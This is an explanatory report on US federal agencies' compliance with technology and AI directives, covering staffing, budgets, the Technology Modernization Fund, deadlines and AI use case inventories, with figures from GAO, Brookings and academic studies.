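The Digital Accountability and Transparency Act (DATA Act) of May 2014 required agencies to publish their spending in a common format on USAspending.gov, so that readers could follow money from an agency's budget account to the grant, contract or loan it paid for. OMB and the Treasury had a year to set the data standards, and agencies had to start reporting by May 2017.

The Treasury built the central system that collected the data. Each agency's finance office had to combine its records with those of the contract and grant offices, which often used separate software. Congress provided no general fund for this, so most agencies paid from existing budgets. Agencies told GAO that competing priorities and limited resources were among their main difficulties.

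Congress required each agency's inspector general, an independent auditor within the agency, to test a statistically valid sample of the agency's data and report publicly on whether it was complete, timely and accurate. GAO also had to carry out reviews. The law set the first inspector general reports for November 2016, six months before agencies had to submit any data. The inspectors general postponed them to November 2017 and issued two more rounds in 2019 and 2021.

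All 24 CFO Act agencies submitted data by the May 2017 deadline, so they would all have earned a perfect score if judged only on whether they published. GAO then compared a sample of the records with the agencies' own files and other official sources. The table gives GAO's 95 percent confidence intervals for the share of records that matched in every applicable field.

| GAO review | Budget records that fully matched | Award records that fully matched |
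|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 56–75% | 0–1% |
| November 2019 | 84–96% | 24–34% |

The test was strict. An award record has dozens of fields, and a wrong address could make it fail even if the dollar amount was right, so the low figures do not mean that nearly all the spending data was useless. Accuracy clearly improved between the two reviews, which nobody outside the agencies could have known without the audits.

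The duty to publish has no end date, and agencies still report to the site. In 2021, the inspectors general completed the last audits the act required.

### Security logs

A security log records what happens on a computer system, such as who signed in, what they opened and where data went. Investigators use logs to work out how an intruder got in. Their value became obvious after hackers broke into SolarWinds, a company whose network management software many agencies used. Biden ordered better logging in May 2021, and OMB set the details that August in memorandum M-21-31.

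OMB created four tiers and gave all agencies except the Department of Defense two years to reach the highest. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) reports which tiers the 23 civilian CFO Act agencies had reached by the deadline.

| Tier | What the agency logs | Due | Agencies, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not effective | Not all of the most critical events | – | 17 |
| 1, basic | All of the most critical events | August 2022 | 3 |
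| 2, intermediate | Events of high and medium criticality | February 2023 | 0 |
| 3, advanced | All required events | August 2023 | 3 |

The three agencies at the top were the Agriculture Department, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration gave much of the credit to work their agencies had begun before the memorandum. Agriculture, for example, had already been merging its security operations centers under an earlier OMB order. The National Science Foundation worked closely with its software provider and bought a better license.

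The 17 agencies at tier 0 were not all doing badly. An agency's tier depended on its weakest systems, so it could meet most of the requirements and still be at tier 0. An official at one agency said it had completed 98 percent of the work for tier 1 but was still at tier 0. The tiers alone did not distinguish that agency from one that had barely started.

GAO's summary puts lack of staff first among agencies' difficulties, but this refers to incident response in general, for which 16 of 24 agencies wanted more people. For logging, agencies mentioned money and storage more often:

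- Seventeen agencies cited funding or resource constraints.
- Seventeen needed more storage.
- Twelve had gaps in their technology or old systems that were hard to adapt.
- Eight of the 23 cited staffing.

Agencies that missed the deadline cited the amount of data they had to collect and a lack of staff, money and time. One was collecting 7 terabytes of logs a day and estimated that it would need to collect 70 to comply. Another said it would have to triple the team responsible. A third estimated that the work would take more than nine years unless it got enough money for contractors. Officials also said that two years was too short to secure funding for the staff, licenses and tools. These explanations come from the agencies themselves, which are more likely to blame their budgets than their management, but OMB later accepted part of the argument.

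The same agencies did better on a related task in GAO's audit, which was to install software that monitors laptops, servers and other devices for signs of attack. OMB wanted it on at least 80 percent of the equipment by the end of September 2023, and 16 of the 23 agencies had reached that level by August. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies' networks, had set aside $257 million for this and another monitoring program. The target also didn't require agencies to cover every device. The money and the target may explain only part of the difference, though, because installing a product on laptops is simpler than overhauling logs on every system.

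GAO recommended that 19 agencies finish the logging work. All 19 recommendations were still open in May 2026 because, according to GAO, the agencies had not provided enough evidence to close them. Meanwhile, CISA and Microsoft tested free advanced logging with a few agencies in 2024 and later extended it to all agencies, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

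On May 22, 2026, OMB withdrew M-21-31, so agencies that never met the 2021 standard no longer have to. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) acknowledged that the standard had improved agencies' basic abilities, but wrote that some requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of logs with no clear use, had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

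Under the replacement, M-26-14, each system still gets the level of its weakest element, but agencies report the percentage of their systems at each level, so they can show progress even if a few old systems lag behind the rest. Vought also let agencies focus on the logs that matter most for spotting and investigating attacks.

The new timetable is tighter than the old one. CISA had 90 days to publish a technical guide, and agencies must reach the advanced level within 320 days of its release. If CISA met its deadline, the agencies' deadline is July 6, 2027, less than 14 months after the memorandum. Agencies had said two years was too short to get funding, and the new memorandum provides no money. Its minimum requirements also include six months of searchable logs, while its advanced level requires only three.

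### Six years for open data guidance

In these four cases, agencies at least knew what they had to do. The open data law, which Congress passed in December 2018 and Trump signed on January 14, 2019, required agencies to list their data sets and make more of them public, following guidance from OMB. OMB issued that guidance on January 15, 2025, six years and a day after the signing. GAO had warned in October 2020 that the lack of guidance could hold agencies back. OMB issued its guidance under the AI in Government Act about three years and three months after that act became law.

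### The four cases compared

The four cases were chosen for contrast, not at random, so they cannot show how often technology mandates succeed. They also differ in too many ways to prove which feature caused which result.

| Mandate | Staff | Money | Reporting design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 conversion | Agency staff and contractors, with a White House coordinator | More than $8 billion, including about $3.35 billion in emergency funds | Quarterly OMB reports and congressional grades; a date nobody could move | 99.9% of listed critical systems ready; few failures affected the public |
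| FITARA | Chief information officers, half of whom initially had no line to the agency's leadership | No special fund; expected to save money | Public grades twice a year, partly based on agencies' own ratings | Agencies with a C or better rose from 7 to 24; thousands of data centers closed; the scorecard lapsed after September 2024 |
| DATA Act | Finance, contract and grant offices, with a central system at the Treasury | Mostly existing budgets | Public data, which inspectors general and GAO tested | All 24 large agencies published on time; fully matching award records rose from at most 1% to 24–34% |
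| Security logs (M-21-31) | Agency security teams; 8 of 23 agencies cited staffing problems | Mostly existing budgets; 17 of 23 agencies cited funding or resource constraints | All-or-nothing tiers | 3 of 23 agencies met the deadline; OMB replaced the requirement in 2026 |

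## Staff and money

When agencies fell behind on security logs, 17 of 23 cited money and eight cited staffing. AI directives also depend on money and staff. An agency's head assigns the task to an official, who looks for employees who can do the work, tries to hire more or brings in a contractor, and asks for money if the current budget won't cover the cost.

OMB's 2024 memorandum gave agencies 60 days to name a chief AI officer, but recruiting a specialist takes months, and agencies start planning an annual budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. A new chief AI officer therefore usually has to start with the people and money the agency already has.

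### An official with another job

Wang and colleagues found that 80 of 266 agencies (30 percent) had publicly named a chief AI officer by October 20, 2024. The 266 include bureaus inside larger departments, and it was unclear whether every bureau needed its own officer. When each department and its bureaus are counted as one agency, 76 percent had named an officer, including all 24 CFO Act agencies. Some of the others may have given OMB a name without publishing it.

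Of the 80 officers, 71 (89 percent) already had another main job. Twenty-nine percent were also chief information officers, who run an agency's technology, and 15 percent were chief data officers.

In anonymous interviews with the researchers, several of these officials called the double role a practical answer to tight deadlines and budgets, because a serving executive already knew the agency's systems and data. Others thought small agencies didn't have enough AI work for a full-time officer. Officers at larger agencies saw more value in a dedicated post, because answering questions from Congress, oversight bodies and reporters could leave a part-time officer with little time for anything else.

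Only the Justice Department chose someone from outside government, a professor of computer science and public affairs. Wang and colleagues found that 45 of the 80 had worked with technology elsewhere, but only a minority of these had worked mainly on AI. Three officers had doctorates in computer science. One interviewee felt that even the council where the chief AI officers meet had too little knowledge of AI.

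Experience in cybersecurity or data management helps a chief AI officer run an inventory or write a policy. The officer doesn't need to be able to build a model, but the officer or someone else in the agency has to be able to judge whether a test of an AI system is meaningful.

The 60-day deadline explains only part of the preference for insiders. Few agencies could recruit an outside executive that quickly, but Wang and colleagues point out that agencies had known about the role since Biden's order of October 2023, almost a year before the count.

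Senior officials at the White House have also combined AI with other jobs. In *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an OMB spokesperson describes Barbaccia, the departing federal chief information officer, as chief AI officer too. In November 2026 Jay Clayton, already director of national intelligence with AI duties at the White House, took on a third job as interim head of its cyber office. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that he will fill the post while the nominee for national cyber director seeks Senate confirmation.

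Turnover adds to the problem. *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, published in October 2026 by the Washington think tank Brookings, follows 27 former chief AI officers and concludes that the post mostly reinforced the careers they already had. By then, at least 27 people had left a role that OMB made compulsory across the government only in March 2024.

### Finding people who know AI

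The officer also needs staff. In their 2024 compliance plans, agencies were much more likely to propose training current employees than adding new ones. Of the 42 plans Wang and colleagues read, 37 described training. Seventeen named a specific hiring authority the agency meant to use, such as permission from OPM to skip parts of the normal competitive hiring process. Five mentioned setting up an AI team, and seven mentioned expanding one.

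The best evidence on recruitment comes from job advertisements. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analyzed more than 56,000 technical job listings that agencies had posted since 2016. Just over 1,600, or slightly less than 3 percent, mentioned AI skills. The annual number of these AI listings rose from none in 2016 to 184 in 2021 and 318 in 2024, when they made up about 8 percent of technical listings.

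These figures count job advertisements, so they don't show how many people agencies hired. One listing can fill several posts, and some new employees have AI skills that their job descriptions didn't mention. Brookings found that some recent listings for jobs meant to speed up AI adoption mentioned neither AI nor technology, which may have discouraged suitable applicants.

The growth in 2024 followed the AI talent surge, a hiring drive under Biden's October 2023 order. The order's task force on AI talent expected about 250 new hires by the summer of 2024 and another 500 between September 2024 and September 2025. They were to build and test models, manage AI projects, train colleagues and advise on the legal risks of misuse. To hire quickly, agencies used an expedited process for a third of all AI listings, compared with 17 percent of other technical listings.

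Even an expedited process runs into older obstacles, and Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) describes several. Personnel offices typically lack the capacity to recruit technical staff. Congress designed the pay and job classification system in the 1940s with clerical work in mind. Candidates may also wait a long time for a security clearance.

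The Chance to Compete Act of 2024 requires agencies to test candidates' technical skills instead of relying on self-assessments. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains government leaders, warns that agencies lack the money for such tests. It also says Congress gets too little information about which technical jobs agencies can't fill. The law is another unfunded directive, and the offices that must carry it out would also have to hire the staff for the other directives.

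### The 2025 cuts

In February 2025 the Trump administration began large cuts to the federal workforce. Firings and resignations reduced it by about 250,000 people, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led for its first four months, was an initiative to cut waste and modernize technology.

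People who had joined during the talent surge were especially vulnerable to the cuts. New federal employees serve a probationary period of up to three years, depending on the agency, during which managers can dismiss them more easily. At least a quarter of the AI job listings since 2016 had appeared in 2024 or later, so many of the people who got those jobs were still on probation when the cuts began. The surge also had seven months left at that point.

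Nobody has published a count of how many AI specialists left. Brookings infers the damage from the timing and from what happened to well-known technical teams:

- GSA closed 18F, a small unit that built digital services for other agencies.
- The White House turned the US Digital Service into the home of DOGE. It had been one of the six central offices behind the 13 requirements that GAO found complete in 2024.
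- Nearly every member of the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon's team for urgent software problems, resigned in April 2025.

This is good evidence that the government lost experienced technologists, but weaker evidence about AI oversight, because these teams mostly built and repaired software. But some of them also helped other agencies adopt new technology, and an agency that loses its software engineers has fewer people who could learn to check an AI system.

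Recruitment fell as well. In its April 2026 report, Brookings counted 160 listings since the start of 2025 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. There were 318 AI listings in 2024 alone. The two counts may be based on slightly different definitions, but the decline is large. Agencies were also advertising fewer jobs of every kind.

Meanwhile, the workload grew as the number of AI uses agencies reported rose from 710 in 2023 to more than 3,600 in 2025. Clearer reporting instructions account for some of the increase, but Brookings thinks agencies were also using more AI.

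Some safeguards depend on having enough people. Keeping a "human in the loop" means that an employee checks what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it. A technology official at the Agriculture Department called this untenable because of cuts, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). This is one official's opinion, but if a system produces more output while the number of reviewers falls, each reviewer has to check faster or let some of it through unchecked.

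By mid-2026 the government was recruiting again. OPM was using methods the Biden administration had also used, such as job sites for college students and postings shared by several agencies (Newhouse, 2026, *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*). In August OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33 percent of outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). Three months later, a Treasury unit that provides shared services was looking for technology staff after broad cuts (FedScoop, 2026, *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent*).

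### The US Tech Force

The main replacement program is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025. It recruits early-career technologists for two years of government service. OPM handles applications centrally and offers candidates to agencies, so agencies don't have to run their own searches. The goal for the first group was 1,000 people.

FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that OPM had hired about 200 people for the program by May, but only ten had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by November 17. Kupor, OPM's director, said the program was "going really well," and his agency insists it will reach the goal. At the summer and fall pace of roughly 90 starts a month, the program would reach 1,000 in the spring of 2027.

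The gap in May shows that choosing candidates is only part of hiring. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said that onboarding new people takes a long time even when Tech Force has found them. Pete Waterman, who directs the government's program for approving cloud services, wrote in a post that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult for Tech Force. His employer, GSA, temporarily placed him on leave after the post.

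OPM is also creating versions of the program for individual departments. NASA Force began in March 2026. *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) describes the Defense Department's version.

Tech Force's 500 engineers are a real addition to agency staff, but they may not all work on AI oversight. The program recruits for technology work in general, and agencies may well prefer to use new engineers to build things. Those who started in May 2026 will also finish their two-year terms in May 2028. Brookings considers fixed-term programs useful but argues that agencies also need permanent technologists who know how the agency buys technology and can keep a project going after each group leaves.

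### Evidence that short staffing slows agencies

Agencies have a reason to blame missed deadlines on a lack of staff, so evidence that doesn't rely on their explanations is valuable. Two studies of federal regulation provide some.

*Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) analyzed more than 22,000 regulations reviewed by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of OMB that reviews important draft regulations before agencies publish them. Political conditions affected how long reviews took, but reviews also took longer when the office had too few people and too much work. Under those conditions, the president was less able to speed up priority rules.

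This result is more persuasive because many people regard the office as the president's own instrument, so resistance from career officials is a less likely cause of delay there than at an agency further from the president. If short staffing slows the president's priorities even there, it probably does so elsewhere.

Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, tested the idea more widely by combining data on more than 5,000 rulemakings from three presidencies with over 115 million federal personnel records and a survey of executives who work on regulations. By capacity he means the expertise, experience and teamwork an agency needs to choose a policy and get it through the required procedure. After accounting for the president's priorities and degree of control over the agency, he found that agencies with low capacity were less likely to finish their rules, and that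 strong presidential control didn't make up for the lack of capacity.

Bednar concludes that presidents need both control and capacity, because an agency may refuse an order if the president lacks control over it, and can't carry the order out if it lacks capacity. He also warns that tighter presidential control may make it harder for an agency to hire experts. That would be a problem for any administration that tried to enforce its AI directives by replacing or pressuring the people who have to implement them.

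Both studies are observational. An agency with too few staff may also have weak managers or harder rules to write, and statistical controls can't account for every such difference. Neither study covers AI directives. Writing a regulation takes a team a long time, while an agency head can name a chief AI officer quickly, so the results are a better guide to demanding tasks, such as testing an AI system for errors, than to appointments.

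### Buying help

Agencies that can't hire specialists can pay a company for their work, and many do. The 2025 inventories include information on who developed more than 1,600 AI uses. Contractors worked on about 63 percent of these, alone or with agency staff. Among fully deployed uses, the share was 72 percent. Brookings, which made the count, notes that most entries lack this information, so the true shares could be quite different.

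For projects that agencies had not yet deployed, in-house work and contracting were about equally common. Brookings suggests that these newer projects may rely less on contractors because agencies are getting better at building their own systems. Or agencies may be able to build a prototype but need a company to turn it into a working service. Researchers can't settle the question from the inventories, because many entries have no identifier for following a project from year to year.

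Contracting replaces some technical work with supervision, which also takes technical skill. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) divides a purchase into three phases:

1. Before the award, the agency works out what it needs and asks companies for offers.
2. To make the award, it compares the offers, negotiates a price and chooses a company.
3. After the award, it monitors the company's performance until the contract ends.

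Each phase can go wrong if nobody at the agency understands the product. In some cases GAO examined, companies brought AI products to agencies that had not asked for any, so officials had to judge whether the product solved a problem they had. During negotiations, the agency needs to secure rights to the data it will want later. It also needs test data that resemble the cases the system will handle, because a model can do well on a company's chosen examples and poorly on the agency's own records.

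Monitoring matters more for AI than for most office software, because a company may have trained its model on flawed data and a model's performance can decline over time. Agencies also often buy AI as a service, in which the company runs the system and supplies the results. The agency may never handle the model, and if no one on its staff can design a test, it has to take the company's word for how well the system works.

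GAO studied 13 AI purchases at the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA. The purchases were not a random sample, but the four agencies include some of the government's most experienced buyers of AI. None of the four systematically recorded what its staff had learned, such as which contract terms on data rights or testing had worked, so this knowledge can be lost when the employee who negotiated a contract leaves. Officials said their agencies' policies didn't require such records. OMB wanted agencies to share these lessons through an online collection that GSA had developed, but GSA wasn't systematically recording its own. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

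### What agencies asked for

Agencies can't fund a new office unless Congress provides the money, so their budget requests indicate how seriously they took the AI directives. Wang and colleagues read the agencies' requests for fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024.

| Content of the request for fiscal 2025 | Agencies (of 266) |
|---|---|
| Discusses AI activities | 94 |
| Sets out a separate amount for AI | 60 |
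| Asks for staff to support the chief AI officer | 20 |
| Asks for money for the chief AI officer | 18 |
| Asks for money for a dedicated AI program or office | 16 |

The remaining 172 agencies, or 65 percent, made no specific request for AI. Outside the Defense Department, agencies that sought funding for their chief AI officer's office requested $270,000 on average, which might pay for one or two senior employees. The Transportation Department requested $552,000. Staffing requests, again excluding Defense, ranged from one to nine full-time positions per agency.

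The Department of Defense asked for $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer. That is about 1,600 times the average at other agencies, but the Defense office runs AI projects for the military, while a typical civilian office coordinates and checks the work of others.

Small budget requests don't prove that agencies did little. A chief information officer who takes on AI as well can use existing staff, whose cost doesn't appear under "AI" in a budget. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that uncertainty about the budget may have discouraged requests. Still, agencies identified barriers to using AI responsibly in two-thirds of the 42 compliance plans, with lack of money and lack of expertise among the most common. The Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded."

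Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, found 1,743 new federal contracts from between September 2023 and March 2026 with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the description. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion to these contracts. Their previous analysis, which covered a shorter period up to September 2023, had found $675 million.

If agencies used every option in the newer contracts, the total would reach $91.8 billion. Defense accounts for 98.9 percent of this potential value, which leaves about $1 billion for the rest of the government. The Department of Health and Human Services has $138 million and NASA has $45 million. Denford and colleagues would have missed AI that agencies bought as part of a larger software package, so civilian agencies may spend more than these figures show.

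These contracts mostly pay for AI products and services, not for the officials who check them. Spending on AI can therefore rise steeply without any increase in the oversight budget, and each new contract gives the same few people more to supervise.

### Why the money comes late

The federal budget process begins about a year and a half before the fiscal year it funds, so agencies must, as Brookings points out, forecast what AI will be able to do long before they can spend money on it. Directives can also arrive after work on the budget has begun. Work on the fiscal 2025 budget started around April 2023, six months before Biden's order and almost a year before OMB's memorandum required chief AI officers.

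The table uses the 18-month rule to show, for each recent directive, the first fiscal year that agencies could plan from the start with the directive already issued.

| Directive | Issued | First full budget cycle | Money available from | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Fiscal 2026 | October 2025 | Trump had revoked it in January 2025 |
| M-24-10 | March 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | October 2025 | OMB had replaced it in April 2025 |
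| M-25-21 | April 2025 | Fiscal 2027 | October 2026 | Risk controls had been due since April 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Fiscal 2029 | October 2028 | – |

The first two directives were no longer in force by the time a budget planned around them could take effect. M-25-21's deadline for agencies to put the risk controls for high-impact AI in place fell six months before the start of the first budget year that could be planned around it.

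The process does leave some room for late additions. Eighteen agencies asked for money for their chief AI officers in fiscal 2025, although the planning had started before the role was compulsory. An agency can also pay for a new task by taking money from an old one, as Young invited agency heads to do in the memorandum. This works for a small task, but for a larger one an official has to persuade colleagues to give up part of their budget for a directive that the next president may revoke.

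Congress can delay the money further by not passing a budget on time. Fiscal 2026 opened with a government shutdown, and fiscal 2027 opened under a continuing resolution, a temporary law that funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level. The resolution prohibits agencies from starting any project or activity that had no funding in fiscal 2026, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026). Until Congress passes a full budget, an agency can give an AI task to an office that already has money, but it can't open a new program for the task.

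As a result, agencies that had asked for new AI money for fiscal 2027 were still waiting for it in early December 2026, 20 months after OMB issued M-25-21.

### The Technology Modernization Fund

Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in December 2017 to help agencies replace outdated computer systems. Agencies can avoid part of the budget delay by applying to the fund when they have a project ready. The agency submits a plan with estimates of costs and savings to a board led by the federal chief information officer, and GSA transfers the money if the board approves.

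The money is usually a loan. Agencies must normally begin repaying it within a year of the first transfer and finish within five years. GSA has tightened the terms, setting a minimum repayment of 50 percent for new projects in February 2024 and giving priority since May 2025 to projects that will repay the full amount. It may accept less for urgent security or modernization problems.

After a call for AI proposals in 2024, the fund supported $51 million in projects. These included $18.2 million for the State Department to use generative AI in diplomacy and $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's unit for testing frontier models, which has since been renamed. The fund can therefore help such a unit get started.

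The loan is much less suited to paying for oversight year after year. A reviewer's salary continues after the loan ends, and reviewing AI systems rarely produces savings that could repay it, so the agency would still have to find the money in a later budget. Brookings adds that the application requires extensive paperwork and a detailed multiyear plan, and that uncertainty about repayment may deter agency leaders.

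Savings have been slow to appear even from ordinary technology projects. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) covers 68 projects at 40 agencies, which had received about $1.03 billion by June 2025. Twenty-four of the projects were expected to save $1.06 billion but had so far saved only $13.5 million. GAO didn't find this surprising, because nearly all of the savings were due in fiscal 2027 or later. But the estimates may be too high. Of six completed projects that were expected to save money, four had fallen short or were about to. Veterans Affairs has since cut the expected savings from its identity verification project from $210 million to $35 million.

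The fund is also small. Agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80 percent of it on running and maintaining existing systems. In its first seven years, the fund invested a total equal to about 1 percent of what agencies spend on information technology in one year.

The Technology Modernization Fund was supposed to supplement unsteady budgets, but its legal authority has also been unsteady. That authority expired on December 12, 2025, which limited the use of up to $200 million, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *To fix federal IT, we need the Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). OpenOMB's *Technology Modernization Fund*, a page of OMB spending records, shows that the fund began that fiscal year with $292.8 million uncommitted. So for about two months the fund had money but couldn't make new investments.

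Congress then renewed the fund only until September 30, 2026. Posilkin (2026), in *Congress reauthorized the Technology Modernization Fund through the fiscal year*, argued that this extension could not be the last because modernization needs sustained support. She was the fund's acting director, so she had a stake, but projects that take several years do need a lender that will still be operating. The continuing resolution extended the fund again, until December 11, when the agencies' own temporary funding runs out.

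## Deadlines, definitions and public reporting

More staff and money can't help an agency that doesn't know a directive applies to it. Several AI directives left agencies to work out whether they had to comply, what counted as AI, and whether to file anything if they had no AI. A directive's wording also sets its deadlines, and the reporting form determines how easily outsiders can see which agencies missed them.

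### Who had to comply

The 2019 order required each "implementing agency" with regulatory powers to produce an Agency AI Plan on regulating AI outside government. It left the co-chairs of a White House committee on AI to decide which agencies those were. OMB's memorandum supplied a template and a deadline of May 2021 but didn't list the agencies. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the committee which agencies had to comply and got no answer.

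GAO found that the White House science office had never told the agencies themselves which ones it had designated, and recommended in 2023 that it send them a list. The office disagreed, and the recommendation was still open in July 2024, three years after the plans were due. An agency that published no plan may have violated the order or may not have been required to publish one, and readers could not tell which from the order alone.

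The AI use case inventory had a broader scope, but neither the 2020 order nor the first instructions, from the council of federal chief information officers (the CIO Council), specified whether a bureau should file its own inventory or report through its department. Nearly all the published inventories covered a whole department, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology filed separately from the rest of Commerce. When a department's inventory omitted a bureau, readers couldn't tell whether the bureau had no AI or had never replied. The Energy Department, for example, listed 45 uses from three offices, but none from its fossil energy office, which had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020.

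Agencies with no AI had no instructions. They could post a statement, as the Department of Housing and Urban Development did, or post nothing and look the same as agencies that had ignored the order.

The definition of AI caused more trouble. It included any artificial system "designed to approximate a cognitive task", which could cover much ordinary software. The order exempted AI research and AI embedded in common commercial products but didn't clearly define either exemption. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration listed 36 uses, which Lawrence and colleagues describe as scientific research. Customs and Border Protection left out the facial recognition service it uses on travelers entering and leaving the country, even though it had published six privacy assessments of the service and built a website about it.

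Lawrence and colleagues argue that this vagueness made the shortage of expertise worse, because every agency had to make legal and technical decisions that the White House could have made once for all of them.

### What a deadline does

The same study reports that agencies were more likely to carry out the executive orders' requirements that had a deadline. The figures in its appendix support this only narrowly. Agencies had verifiably completed 7 of the 22 tasks with a deadline (32 percent) and 4 of the 17 without one (24 percent). Two more completed tasks without a deadline would have reversed the result.

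Agencies met none of the deadlines in the AI in Government Act, most of which were for OMB or OPM. Timing may have contributed. The Act became law in December 2020, after Trump had lost the election, so all its deadlines fell in the next president's term. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that agencies may take a directive less seriously if they doubt it will last.

The record on AI deadlines is poor but not unusual, since missed deadlines are common across the government. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester 2024) reports that agencies missed more than 1,400 of the deadlines Congress set between 1995 and 2014, or over half. Sylvester's example is the REAL ID Act of 2005, on security standards for driver's licenses. Federal agencies planned to begin rejecting noncompliant licenses in May 2025, 17 years after the original deadline. Agencies sometimes never issue the required rule, according to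 *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty 2019).

An agency often faces few consequences for acting late. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* describes a range of options for Congress. Congress can set no date, in which case the agency has to act "within a reasonable time", or it can set a nonbinding target, a firm deadline, or a firm deadline with a penalty for missing it. People affected by a delay can sue to make an agency take certain specific actions. A lawsuit is a more realistic threat when a company is waiting for a permit than when an agency hasn't published a list of its software, because few people could show that the missing list had harmed them.

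Firm deadlines also have drawbacks. In *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, Gersen and O'Connell (2008) treat control over timing as one of the ways Congress, the president and the courts control agencies, alongside budgets and appointments. They study empirically how long agency actions take, whether agencies use alternative procedures, and how much the public participates. A hurried agency can save time by choosing a faster procedure or listening to fewer people. A rule may then come out on schedule but with mistakes that a longer consultation would have caught.

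AI inventories and plans don't require public comment, so haste is more likely to show up as thin or faulty content. One remedy is to publish on time and correct the document later. The EPA (2026) released its 2025 inventory on February 10, 2026, 13 days late, and posted revised versions in April and May. This approach works only if someone remains responsible for the document after the deadline.

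Deadlines also need to allow for events outside an agency's control. Internal guidance from June 2025, which FedScoop obtained, gave agencies until November 4 to send their inventories to OMB and until December 2 to publish them. After the 43-day government shutdown, the administration moved the publication date to January 28, 2026. The new date kept it clear which agencies were late, when most would otherwise have had an excuse.

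### The first inventories

The CIO Council's instructions of October 2021 required agencies to publish their first inventories by March 2022. Lawrence and colleagues checked for the inventories in fall 2022. Since nobody had settled which agencies had to file, they calculated the results in six ways.

| Agencies counted in late 2022 | Without an inventory | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with bureaus counted separately | 168 | 220 | 76% |
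| All, with each department counted once | 61 | 78 | 78% |
| More than 400 employees, bureaus separate | 78 | 125 | 62% |
| More than 400 employees, departments once | 21 | 37 | 57% |
| Known to use AI, bureaus separate | 23 | 49 | 47% |
| Known to use AI, departments once | 11 | 23 | 48% |

The 76 percent figure does not measure noncompliance, because it includes agencies that had no AI and so perhaps nothing to file. The last two rows are more informative because they cover agencies where an earlier survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, had found machine learning. Nearly all of these agencies should have had something to report, but at least 47 percent had published no inventory.

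The paper gives two slightly different figures for the last row. Its table shows 11 of the 23 agencies without an inventory, but its text reports that only 11 had published one, which would leave 12 without. The share without one is therefore either 48 or 52 percent.

The inventories that did exist were often incomplete. GAO examined the fiscal year 2022 inventories of 20 large agencies and found that only five gave comprehensive information on every use. Some of the others left out required details, such as whether a system was planned or already running. The 20 agencies listed about 1,200 current and planned uses in total and reported about 200 of them as in use.

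Public attention seems to have improved reporting. After the Stanford researchers released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation of why they had none. All but one of those that posted an inventory were CFO Act agencies, over whose management OMB has particular authority. Lawrence and colleagues take this as a sign that White House pressure matters. Some of these agencies may have been preparing their inventories anyway.

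### A standard form

According to GAO, the CIO Council revised its instructions in 2023 and again in August 2024, when it added standard stages of development and 11 topic areas. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the next set of instructions, answers most of the questions that the 2020 order left open.

The form has 23 fields, though not every use needs all of them. The fields include the problem the AI should solve, its stage of development, who built it and whether it uses personal data. Deployed high-impact uses have nine more fields, on topics such as testing, monitoring and appeals. Agencies must include systems that a contractor built or that are embedded in other software. They must also list a discontinued use once more, marked as retired, before dropping it. When unsure whether to list a use, they should "err on the side of inclusion".

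Each agency must post its inventory in a machine-readable format at the /ai page of its main website. An agency without AI must notify OMB and post a notice on the same page. Agencies may withhold information if the law allows it, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment, and they must still publish the rest of the entry.

OMB also made reporting easier for everyday software. The instructions list 20 common uses, including transcribing meetings, drafting documents and writing code, that an agency can report once for all its offices. This spares agencies from writing thousands of nearly identical entries, but it makes the number of entries a poor measure of how much AI federal employees use. A model that only three scientists use gets a full entry, while a chatbot with 10,000 users may take up one line. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes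 an OMB official who said that more than three-quarters of CFO Act agencies reported giving at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot in 2025.

### Conflicting counts for 2025

OMB's combined list for 2025 contains 3,611 AI uses. Published accounts differ on how much the list grew from 2024 and how many agencies reported.

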